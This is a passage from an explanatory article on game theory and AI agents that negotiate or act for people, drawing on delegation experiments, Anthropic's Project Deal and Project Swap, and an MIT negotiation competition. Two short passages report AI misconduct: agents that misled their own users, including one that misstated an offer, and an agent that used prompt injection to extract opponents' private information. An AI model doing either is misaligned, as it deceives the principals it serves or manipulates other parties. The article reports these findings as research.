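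Deciding in advance doesn't always make people kinder. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite three studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish, and closer to game theory's rational player, than people usually are in person. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* also reviews experiments in which delegation increased dishonesty and participants preferred to leave the cheating implicit in the agent's design. A forecaster therefore can't correct the equilibrium prediction just by adding cooperation.

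### Reaching a shared target

Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested delegation with the collective-risk dilemma, a model of problems like climate change, where a group must contribute now to avoid a likely loss later. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance they all lose what they have left.

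Suppose each player settles on a total contribution in advance. If nobody contributes, each expects 0.1 × 40 = 4. Nobody gains by contributing alone, because one player can't reach 120, so this is an equilibrium. If everyone gives 20, each keeps 20. Anyone who gave less would make the group miss the target and could expect at most 4, so this is also an equilibrium. Any unequal split of exactly 120 is an equilibrium too, provided nobody gives more than 36. Average welfare in equilibrium is therefore either 4 or 20, and in the better case an individual may get anything from 4 to 40.

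The experiment compared four kinds of group:

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six ready-made agents that participants chose | 13 of 15 |
| Six agents that participants programmed | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

Delegation seems to have helped, but the experiment was small. In total, 20 of the 23 groups made up entirely of agents succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 groups of people. A gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in five.

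Participants who chose a ready-made agent had five options. Three of the agents gave 0, 2 or 4 in every round. Another gave only if the other players had given at least 10 between them in the previous round, and the last gave only if they had given 10 or less. All five stopped once the fund reached the target of 120. If everyone picks the agent that gives 2, the group reaches the target exactly, each player keeps 20, and nobody gains by switching. If everyone picks the agent that gives 4, the group reaches the target in five rounds and each player still keeps 20. But a player who switched to the agent that gives nothing would keep all 40, because the other five agents would still reach the target one round later. Yet a model based on people's direct play underestimated how often participants would choose the agent that gives 4 and overestimated how often they would choose the one that gives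 nothing.

Among participants who programmed their own agents, 41% made one that gave more when the others gave too little, and only 8% made one that never gave anything. Payoffs varied more with agents than without them, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Equilibrium requires correct expectations, but people misjudged the machines. In the mixed groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people believed that humans had contributed more, when the agents had contributed slightly more.

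*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 115 groups, and a less favourable result. Each group had four players, who started with 40 each, and a target of 80. If a group missed the target, its members had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had left. If nobody contributes, each player expects 0.5 × 40 = 20. If everyone gives 20, each keeps 20. Both outcomes are equilibria with the same expected payoff. A group that contributes but misses the target does worse. If it puts in 78, for example, its members are left with an expected 10.25 each.

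In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups with programmed agents reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played directly. Most of the difference came from a version in which players could give any whole number from 0 to 4 each round. There, 91% of the groups that played directly succeeded, but only about half of those that delegated did. People who played directly could watch the fund and adjust each round, but those who delegated had to fill in a table in advance. The table set a response to each average contribution by the others and a point at which to switch to a second set of responses. The groups that delegated aimed for roughly the right amount but often ended up well above or below it.

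Delegation did make people more persistent. All the groups then played an unexpected second game. People who had delegated and failed raised their contributions, while groups that had failed by playing directly gave less than those that had succeeded, though only seven groups had failed this way. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who decide in advance are in a "cold" state of mind and less inclined to retaliate. Delegators could also see one another's programs between the games, so they may have realised that a low contribution came from a badly set rule rather than selfishness.

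In this experiment, people who delegated contributed in more of the rounds, however many options they had, but programming errors kept this from making their groups more successful. Most people now instruct AI agents in words instead of filling in tables, which probably avoids some of these errors but leaves more room for misunderstanding.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed a game closer to everyday trade. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for each of the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Over nine turns, players propose swaps, such as seven red chips for three green ones. If both other players accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade.

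The full set of equilibria is too complicated to work out, but one is easy to find. If everyone refuses every offer and proposes only to give one chip for ten, nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Nobody trades in this equilibrium, which makes it a poor forecast of what people do. Perfect efficiency is also unlikely, because Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining rules can guarantee it when values are private and people may misstate them. Qian and colleagues therefore measured results against the highest total gain possible if all the values were known and nobody ended up worse off.

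They had 216 people play, then gave the same starting chips to groups of agents running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to groups of a statistical agent built for the game. The statistical agent assigned probabilities to the other players' possible values and ruled out any that didn't fit their responses. It then proposed the swap with the highest

expected gain = chance that someone accepts × own gain if they do.

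By this rule, a swap that would earn $2 with a 50% chance of acceptance is better than one that would earn 80 cents with a 90% chance. The statistical agents asked for a lot and were often refused, but they gained the most, reaching 74% of the maximum in the simplest version. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes as many as five chips for one, and the other agents usually accepted.

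A principal could therefore get about the same result from GPT-4o as from bargaining in person, but only in this setting. Each type of player bargained only with others of the same type, and an agent that readily gives chips away could do much worse against one that asks for a lot. Both language models are long out of date.

The experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (February 2026) used this game. Each of its 81 groups of three players played the game three times, with a different kind of AI help each time. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't veto it. Players could also make any move without help.

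All three kinds of help ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qian and colleagues had found that this model couldn't make basic profitable trades, but with more elaborate prompts, groups of agents using it reached 0.595 of the maximum gain in simulations, compared with 0.537 for groups of people without AI. The table shows the share of the maximum gain that groups reached with each kind of help, and what the participants would choose if they played again.

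| Help available | Share of maximum gain | Participants who would choose it | Proposals made with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier groups) | 0.537 | 21% | 0% |
| Adviser | 0.543 | 44% | 55% |
| Coach | 0.563 | 15% | 43% |
| Delegate | 0.621 | 19% | 49% |

Groups that had a delegate available gained 0.084 more than the 0.537 gained by groups without help, an increase of about 16%. The paper's abstract calls this increase significant, but it isn't after the paper's own correction for testing three kinds of help at once (the adjusted p-value is 0.10, and researchers usually require less than 0.05). The data on groups without help also come from an earlier study, so participants weren't randomly assigned to have help or not.

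The paper attributes the difference to a "human filter" that applied to the adviser and the coach but not to the delegate, whose proposals reached the other players unchanged. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. Players with a coach changed their own proposals only 31% of the time after reading its comments, and kept to their decision to accept or refuse an offer 96% of the time.

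This can't be the whole explanation. Groups with a delegate available did at least as well as the simulated groups of agents, even though people still made about half of the proposals and three quarters of the responses themselves. The AI also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players with an adviser or a coach less time to think.

Group members who never used the delegate for proposals seemed to gain too. They got 0.218 of the maximum on average, compared with 0.179 for players in the earlier human-only groups and 0.201 for those who did use the delegate. But the 22% increase over the human-only groups is also not significant after the correction (adjusted p = 0.16), and the players who went without help may simply have been better bargainers. In the adviser games, accepted AI proposals were about as common and nearly as good as in the delegate games, yet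 players who made all their own proposals did no better than those in the human-only groups. This also suggests the delegate wasn't the only cause of the increase.

The group averages don't show that players made a mistake by not delegating more, because all three players in a group got access to the delegate together. If most of the benefit goes to the people who receive the better offers, each player may prefer to let the others delegate. Refusing to delegate would then be a best response, even though the group would be worse off. Players also didn't know how good the AI was, because the instructions deliberately left this out.

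The stakes were small as well. Bonuses averaged $4.50, so a gain of 16% was worth about 70 cents. It isn't irrational to give up that much to stay in control. People selling a house might be more willing to use a better negotiator, or more reluctant to give up control.

### How delegation spreads

Evolutionary models replace the single decision with a population in which people copy whoever is doing better. In the standard version, the share x_i of people who use strategy i changes at the rate

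x_i × (f_i − f̄),

where f_i is the average payoff of that strategy and f̄ is the average for the whole population. Unlike a one-shot equilibrium, such a model can predict which of several equilibria a population will reach from a given starting point, and how mistakes affect the result.

*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses a related model to compare playing directly with delegating. The two are identical when nobody makes mistakes, as equilibrium theory says. But people who play directly may slip in any round, while people who delegate may make their mistakes before the game, by entering a wrong setting in their agent's program or picking the wrong ready-made agent. The agent then carries out the mistaken plan perfectly.

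In the version with six players and a 90% risk, groups with programmed agents succeed more often than groups that play directly if the chance of a mistake is below about 16%. For ready-made agents, the limit is about 45%. When people can choose whether to delegate, most end up delegating if that chance is below about 9% with programmed agents or 38% with ready-made ones. Direct play does badly even when slips are rare, because slips let people who never contribute become much more common.

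These comparisons assume that people are equally likely to make a mistake when they play a round, enter a setting or pick an agent. The 2025 experiment gives reason to doubt this, since people hit the target more reliably when they played themselves than when they programmed an agent. The model also predicts that ready-made agents will spread more widely than programmable ones, but in the 2022 experiment, people who had programmed an agent were more willing to delegate again than people who had chosen a ready-made one.

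Generous delegates may not stay successful either. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes an evolutionary model in which people become less cooperative when the machines they deal with are cooperative enough. The agents that always gave 4 in the collective-risk dilemma would be easy to exploit in this way.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models whether people check AI output before using it. In the model, some users accept almost everything and others check carefully, and they change their habits depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Hila describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if everyone checked, but each person saves effort by not checking, so in the equilibrium of a single round nobody checks. Over time, Hila expects one of three outcomes: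 unchecked use takes over, a minority of careful users survives, or institutions set rules that make careful use worthwhile.

To explain how unchecked use could take over, Hila adapts a formula for the benefit of adopting a technology that n people already use:

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn.

P(n) is the quality of the results when n people share the habit, C is the effort required, and r is the gain to each person from one more person doing the same. Quality may fall as errors spread, but the habit can keep growing if rn rises faster than P(n) falls.

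A made-up example shows how this could trap people. Let n be the percentage of users who don't check, and suppose they each get 10 + 0.03n, while users who check each get 18 − 0.08n. If everyone checks, each gets 18. If nobody does, each gets 13, but anyone who starts checking alone gets only 10. Eventually nobody checks if more than about 73% of users start out not checking, and otherwise everyone does.

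With these numbers, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because people prefer to check when enough others do. An employer or regulator would therefore need only a temporary rule that got enough people to check, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma people stop checking as soon as nobody makes them. Hila's paper is purely theoretical, so it is still unclear which of the two games real users are playing.

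## Do agents that bargain for people get the deals theory predicts?

Suppose the seller of a used bike would accept as little as $40 and the buyer would pay as much as $80. Any price in between leaves both better off, and Nash equilibrium alone can't narrow this range. If the seller refuses anything below $75 and the buyer refuses to pay more than $75, neither gains by changing strategy alone. The same is true at $45 or any other price in the range. Economists get more definite forecasts by adding assumptions about time and about what each side knows.

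### Two benchmarks

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model adds time. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction d of the same payoff now. Rubinstein also ruled out empty threats, such as a threat to refuse an offer that is better than anything the player could get by waiting. Only one division is then left. Say the player making an offer can expect a share x. The other player can refuse, make the next offer and get x one round later, which is worth dx now. The proposer therefore offers dx and keeps the rest:

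x = 1 − dx, so x = 1/(1 + d).

If the deal loses 10% of its value each round, the proposer gets about 53% and the other player accepts the first offer. With very short rounds and equally patient players, the split is close to even. But if payoffs lose value twice as fast for one player, that player gets only about a third, even when rounds are very short. Agents that can exchange offers every few seconds should therefore agree at once, at a price that depends on how urgently each principal needs the deal.

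Rubinstein's players know what the deal is worth to each other, but people haggling over a bike usually don't. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that private values generally make full efficiency impossible. A well-known example that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed in 1983 shows how much value can be lost. The seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Both write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise, they don't trade.

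Each side has a reason to shade its price. In the best-known equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at v and a seller who values it at c write down

buyer: (2/3)v + 8.33

seller: (2/3)c + 25.

If a buyer values an item at $80 and a seller values it at $40, the buyer writes $61.67, the seller writes $51.67, and they trade at $56.67. If the buyer's value is $60 instead, the buyer writes $48.33, which is below the seller's price, so they don't trade and miss a possible gain of $20. In general, they trade only if the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does.

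To work out the total loss, let t be the buyer's value minus the seller's, as a fraction of $100. Positive values of t have density 1 − t, so the possible gains are the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The gains in equilibrium are the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. The equilibrium therefore captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%, even though only 56% of the worthwhile trades happen, because the missing trades are those with the least to gain.

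Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other bargaining rules can do better with these values, unless someone subsidises the trade or forces people to take part. Other equilibria under the same rules do worse. If both sides write $50 whenever they would trade at that price, they capture 75% of the gains. If every buyer writes $0 and every seller writes $100, nobody trades, and nobody can gain by changing only their own price. Predicting that the players will reach an equilibrium, without saying which one, therefore rules out results above 84% but not a market with no trade.

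Neither benchmark accounts for the negotiator's skill. The predicted outcome depends on patience in Rubinstein's model and on values in the other, so the forecast stays the same if two people replace their agents with better or worse ones.

### A stronger model gets a better price

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone, and the employees later exchanged the goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

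Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, including the one whose deals were carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to use Opus or the company's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The Opus agents may have picked better opportunities, in which case the estimates are too high.

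Some of the advantage seems to come from the first price an agent names. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents bid. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. In Rubinstein's model, the first offer reflects everything the players know about each other, so an agent can't gain by asking for more.

A better price for one side is a worse price for the other, so it doesn't raise total welfare by itself. The table shows the estimated change in price for each pairing of the two sides' models, assuming the two effects add up.

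| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku seller | no change | $2.45 lower |
| Opus seller | $2.68 higher | $0.23 higher |

In this agent design game, suppose Opus costs each principal $1 more per deal. On price alone, each should choose Opus whatever the other does. But if both do, their advantages largely cancel out, so the price rises by only 23 cents while they spend $2 more between them.

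Stronger agents can still raise welfare if they find trades that weaker ones miss. In the mixed runs, people made about two more deals when they had Opus than when they had Haiku. But some of these may have been deals that people with Haiku would otherwise have made. The all-Opus run that counted had 186 deals, fewer than the average of 199 in the other three runs.

People didn't seem to notice which model got them better deals. Before revealing which run was real, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four runs and asked them to rate the deals. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals averaged 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, although a real preference could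 also go undetected in such a small group. If people can't tell which agent did better when they see both results, they are unlikely to choose the best agent in a market where they see only one result.

### What the agent doesn't know

Both benchmarks assume that whoever makes the offers knows what a deal is worth to the principal, but an AI agent may not. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents may lack this knowledge because people can't state all their preferences and agents can misunderstand those they do state. They expect the problem to be worse for home buyers than for home sellers, because sellers mostly care about price and speed while buyers may care about dozens of things.

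Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents could predict the preferences of the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and had an agent trade for them. Each employee also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared that ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on which book was better in 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

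Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It concludes that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

As a rough calculation, suppose two agents swap books whenever each ranks the other's book higher than its own. If each agent has a 61% chance of being right about which book its principal prefers, and their mistakes are independent, both people gain in 37% of swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%, even though every swap is an improvement by both agents' rankings. The real losses are probably smaller, because agents should make fewer mistakes when a person likes one book much more than the other.

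An agent that negotiates better still can't correct a wrong ranking of what a person wants. The French technology site Clubic reports that 201 people took part and that agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running on Haiku. But the score used Claude's ranking of the books, so it measures how well the agents got what Claude thought people wanted. The gain could be much smaller by people's own rankings.

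One possible remedy is to let agents consult their users as they bargain. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this in 11,200 runs of seven negotiation games with eight models. One side's agent either worked alone from a full description of its user's preferences or could talk to a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra. The other side's agent always worked alone. Access to the user raised that first side's payoff by 13.7% on average. When the user talked to the agent only at the start, the gain was 7.0%, and when the user just sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain.

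The agents without a user already had all the relevant preferences, so missing information can't explain this gain. Agents with a user made more aggressive opening offers on average, and such offers were associated with higher payoffs. The largest gains were 35.8% in a game about the price of a single good and 25.9% in one about splitting $100. In both games, once the two sides agree, more money for one means less for the other. Having a user made no significant difference in two games where players divided several kinds of items and could both gain by finding the right trade. So the user seems to have helped the agent take more from the other side, and the advantage might largely disappear if both agents had a user.

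The simulated user was also an AI model that could advise the agent, and it was sometimes the stronger of the two. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0% from having this user, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. But advice from a stronger model doesn't fully explain the gains, because GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6% when the user was another copy of itself.

Agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of the games with a user. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Users had to approve each deal in these games, so some were deciding on false information. Pan and colleagues found no link between such behaviour and payoffs, so users can't detect it by checking whether their agent gets good deals.

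### Would everyone choose a ruthless agent?

In Project Swap, half the agents were told to be ruthless. The other half were also told to try to make sure that everyone left with a book, and they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless agents. Clubic reports that the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher, a sixth of the stronger model's advantage. Anthropic also reports that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

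Aggressive instructions made little difference in Project Deal either. Items from sellers who had asked for hard bargaining sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for hard bargaining didn't pay less.

Even a small advantage could lead everyone to choose ruthless agents. If a person gains 0.02 from a ruthless agent whatever others choose, a ruthless agent is the dominant choice, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose one. But the advantage in Project Swap appeared in a market where only half the agents were ruthless. If all of them were, more negotiations might fail because neither side would give way.

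In a made-up example, two agents bargain over a gain of 100, and the equilibrium depends on f, the chance that two ruthless agents fail to agree.

| | Second agent cooperative | Second agent ruthless |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperative | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| First agent ruthless | 60, 40 | 50(1 − f), 50(1 − f) |

If f is 10%, two ruthless agents get 45 each on average, which is more than the 40 a cooperative agent would get against a ruthless one. Every principal therefore chooses a ruthless agent, and the market loses 10% of its gains. If f is 40%, two ruthless agents get only 30 each on average, so a cooperative agent does better against a ruthless opponent. In a large market, half the principals then choose each type in equilibrium. Both agents are ruthless in a quarter of the pairs, and 40% of those pairs fail to reach a deal, so the market again loses 10% of its gains.

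The loss is largest, at 20%, when f is 20%. Up to that point everyone chooses ruthless agents, but some principals avoid them when the risk of failure is higher. In this example, ruthless agents do better than cooperative ones in an evenly mixed market whenever f is below 40%. A small advantage like the one in Project Swap could therefore occur whether all principals or only some choose ruthless agents in equilibrium. To tell which, a forecaster would need to know how often two ruthless agents fail to agree.

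The best evidence on failed negotiations comes from a competition at MIT. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 253 people write prompts for negotiating agents. The agents all bargained with one another over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in *PNAS* in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026).

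Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. In negotiations over several issues, such as the lease, they also earned more points overall and created more total value. But they earned less than colder agents from each deal they reached. Agents with more dominant prompts earned more from each deal they reached, but created less total value.

Closing more deals can make up for worse terms. For example, an agent that gets 45 from each deal and closes 80% of its negotiations averages 36 per negotiation, while one that gets 55 but closes only 60% averages 33. In the competition, an agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, and it struggled to earn much. A more successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible.

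This doesn't show that warmth is an equilibrium strategy. An agent's results depended on the other entrants' prompts, and someone might do better by sending a dominant agent into a market full of warm ones. The official ranking also counted total value and the impression an agent left on its opponent, which some principals may not care about. The warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model now long out of date, and newer models may respond differently to a ruthless opponent.

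### Differences between the people who write prompts

The prompts in the MIT competition made a large difference even though every agent used the same model. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found something similar in an experimental market where people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. According to Qian and colleagues' summary of the results, the agents' deals varied more than those people negotiated with each other directly. Differences between the people affected the agents' negotiations through the prompts they wrote.

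Anthropic notes that its finding about instructions is somewhat at odds with this study, in which people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. The difference may be partly due to how the agents got their instructions. In Project Deal, Anthropic based each agent's prompt on an interview conducted by Claude, which could have evened out differences in how well people give instructions. The entrants at MIT wrote their own prompts and had time to test and revise them. Anthropic also compared aggressive instructions with all others, so it could have missed other differences between prompts that mattered more.

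This variation makes individual results hard to forecast. Each benchmark gives the same forecast for two sellers with the same values, patience and opponents, but they may get quite different prices because one wrote a better prompt. An equilibrium model could still predict the average price correctly, but it would be wrong about who gains, and the people who lose may be those who already find it hard to say what they want.

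### Manipulation by the other agent

AI agents can sometimes change how their opponents reason, while players in the standard benchmarks can only misstate what a deal is worth to them. One way to do this is prompt injection, in which an agent hides instructions in its messages that opponents may follow as if they came from their own principal or developer. The agent that claimed the most value in the MIT competition used prompt injection to get its opponents' private information. It also ranked in the bottom 4% for how the other agents rated the experience, which hurt its overall score.

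Manipulation can leave one side with almost nothing and still raise total welfare. In the split-the-difference example, each side expects to get about 42% of the possible gains. Suppose the seller's agent tricks the buyer's agent into revealing its true limit, and the buyer's agent then accepts any price up to that limit. The seller can then make every worthwhile trade at just under the buyer's limit. Together the two sides capture all of the possible gains instead of 84%, but the buyer gets almost none of them. A forecast of total welfare would not show the buyer's loss. Over time, buyers might stop using agents that reveal their limits, and the extra trades would disappear.

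Careful preparation can help an agent resist manipulation and still bargain well. The overall winner at MIT had instructions to analyse its goals, its limits and its opponent's likely priorities before every negotiation, and to keep this analysis from the other side. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked high for both total value (99th percentile) and the value it claimed (93rd).

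Developers may also limit what their agents can do. Clubic, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic is preparing negotiation standards for its agents and has consulted law firms about how to represent a client without crushing the other side. The standards would cover when an agent should check with its user and how much it should distrust the AI it is dealing with. Such rules could stop a company's users from choosing the most ruthless tactics, but people who wanted a ruthless agent could still get one from another company.

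## What forecasts outcomes better than the textbook equilibrium?

In the example with ruthless agents, the equilibrium depended on how often two of them would fail to agree. Theory doesn't supply that number, but an analyst can measure it by letting the agents bargain. Empirical game-theoretic analysis does this for the whole payoff table, then finds the equilibrium using measured payoffs instead of assumed ones. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of such work on auctions, markets, cybersecurity and other games that are too complicated to solve on paper.

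### Building the payoff table from results

The analyst lists the agents that each principal might send, runs every combination many times, and enters the average results in a payoff table. Solving that table gives an equilibrium of the agent design game. To forecast welfare, the analyst has to score each run by what the principals get, such as the price a seller receives, and not by the agents' own ratings of the deal.

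The survey's main example has three bidders and three goods, sold one after another. Each bidder chooses 30%, 50% or 70% and always offers that share of what the next good is worth to them. Because the bidders are interchangeable, Wellman and colleagues needed to simulate only 10 combinations of percentages instead of 27. They ran each one 10,000 times. In the only equilibrium, everyone offers 30% and earns 51.5 on average. If everyone offered 70%, they would earn 22.0.

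This is an equilibrium only among the three rules on the list, and a bidder might do better with a fourth. Analysts therefore look for a strategy that beats the current equilibrium, often by training a new agent against it, then add that strategy and solve the table again. The forecast can get worse before it improves. In one small game from the survey, an analyst adds four strategies one at a time. After the first three additions, a player could gain 3, then 4, then 5 by switching from the solution to a strategy not yet on the list. Only the fourth addition reduces that gain to zero.

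Checking a forecast takes much less work than filling in the table. In the earlier example with 400 possible agents on each side, an analyst who wants to confirm that a pair is an equilibrium needs results for only that pair and the 798 others in which one side switches agents.

### How noise can change the equilibrium

Suppose two firms can each send agent A or agent B to negotiate, and these are the true average payoffs:

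| | Second firm sends A | Second firm sends B |
|---|---|---|
| First firm sends A | 50, 50 | 38, 52 |
| First firm sends B | 52, 38 | 40, 40 |

B is dominant, so both firms send it and get 40 each. The analyst doesn't know these averages and has to estimate them. If individual results have a standard deviation of 20 and the analyst runs 100 negotiations per cell, each estimate has a standard error of 2. The measured table might look like this:

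| | Second firm sends A | Second firm sends B |
|---|---|---|
| First firm sends A | 51, 51 | 37, 50 |
| First firm sends B | 50, 37 | 41, 41 |

No figure is off by more than 2, but A is now the best response to A, so both firms sending A is now an equilibrium. An analyst who picked that equilibrium would forecast an average of 51 instead of 40.

If the errors are independent and the analyst uses the same estimates for both firms, each of the two comparisons is wrong about 24% of the time. The analyst then finds only the true equilibrium in about 58% of cases. In 18%, the analyst also finds a false equilibrium in which both firms send A. In another 18%, each firm seems to do best by sending a different agent from the other's, and in 6%, A looks dominant. The analyst would need about 770 negotiations per cell to get the right answer 95% of the time.

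As a precaution, the analyst can also report near-equilibria. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, then in the measured table nobody can gain more than 2ε by leaving a true equilibrium. With an ε of 2, that limit is 4, and all four combinations in the measured table fall within it, so the analyst can say only that average welfare will be between 39 and 53.

General guarantees of accuracy are often too cautious, though. In another example from Wellman and colleagues, with 20 runs per cell, the standard guarantee allowed payoff errors of up to about 5.6. By randomly redrawing the same results many times, they estimated with 95% confidence that nobody could gain more than 0.72 by leaving the measured equilibrium, and the true figure was 0.01.

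A measured table can also settle questions that equilibrium theory leaves open. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six language models against one another in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. All six defected when they played only once. The researchers then added one of four aids to cooperation: repeated play, a record of past behaviour, a mediator that could play for the agents, or contracts for payments between them. All four can support cooperation in equilibrium, but contracts and mediators worked best in the experiments, and repetition worked much less well when partners changed. The researchers also simulated people switching to the models that earned more. With the aids in place, switching made cooperation considerably more common, so a forecast based on the original mix of models would have underestimated it.

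### Choosing a model by its results

An analyst who builds a table needs access to both sides' agents, but a firm usually sees only its own results. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, studied this situation. In their model-selection game, a firm picks a model in every round without learning which model the other side picked, what it did or how much it earned. The firm's net gain in a round is

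g = (v + λ(1 − c)) / (1 + λ),

where v is the payoff from the game being played, c is the cost of running the model, and λ is the weight on cost. Both v and c run from 0 to 1. Mammadli and colleagues set λ to 1, so a model that costs and earns as little as possible scores the same as one that costs and earns as much as possible.

They used ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and five games: chicken, a Cournot market, a second-price auction, the stag hunt and Colonel Blotto. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both take a risk, but each has a safe option with a lower payoff. In Colonel Blotto, players divide a budget among several battlefields, and whoever puts more into a battlefield wins it.

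Every pair of models first played 300 separate rounds of each game. No model was best at everything, and larger models were only slightly better on average. Llama 3.3 70B earned the most in the Cournot market, scoring 48.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, but Granite 4.1 3B, one of the smallest models, earned the most in chicken and the auction. Models from one family could also behave differently, so a firm that upgraded to a larger version could change how its agent negotiates. The 8-billion-parameter Granite went straight in 96% of its rounds of chicken, while the versions with 3 and 30 billion parameters always swerved.

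Including running costs changed the ranking. In the Cournot market, Llama 3.1 8B earned only 40.4 but cost so little to run that its net gain was the highest, at 69.8 compared with 65.7 for the 70B model. By the same figures, the 70B model is the better choice if λ, the weight given to running costs, is below about 0.51. A firm negotiating over thousands of dollars should probably set λ very low, because running a model usually costs a fraction of a cent per round.

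Mammadli and colleagues then had selection rules choose a model in each of 300 rounds. The table shows the rules' net gains in the Cournot market, on a scale from 0 to 100. The two columns aren't comparable because the opponents differed.

| Selection rule | How it picks a model | Against fixed models | Against other selection rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Favours the best results so far, but tries models it is unsure about | 47.7 | 72.4 |
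| Thompson sampling, last 50 results only | Same, but drops older results | not tested | 65.9 |
| Thompson sampling, discounted | Same, but gives older results less weight | not tested | 63.1 |
| EXP3 | Picks at random, with better odds for models that have done well | not tested | 60.2 |
| RouterDC | Matches the history of play to a model, using earlier training | 36.2 | 59.6 |
| Causal LLM Router | Picks at random, with better odds for models it estimates to be good | 31.3 | 59.1 |
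| Language model | Llama 3.3 70B reads the record and chooses | 26.9 | 40.9 |

Thompson sampling also did best against fixed models in the other four games. The three rules designed for changing conditions did worse than the plain version, even when the opponents were changing their models too. Each result comes from one run per pairing, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

Even Thompson sampling did worse than a firm that used the best single model throughout, which had a net gain of 72.6 in the Cournot market. Most of the gap came from running costs, because Thompson sampling spent much more by trying expensive models. From the market itself, it earned 39.4 and the best single model earned 45.2. An equilibrium forecast assumes that each firm already uses its best response, but even the best selection rule was well short of that after 300 rounds of trial and error.

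In the separate rounds between fixed models, the researchers could reliably detect a larger share of the differences between models as they added runs, up to about 150 per pairing. Some differences were still undetectable at 300. In Colonel Blotto, nearly all the models split their budgets evenly, so the choice of model made little difference.

### A new model that nobody uses

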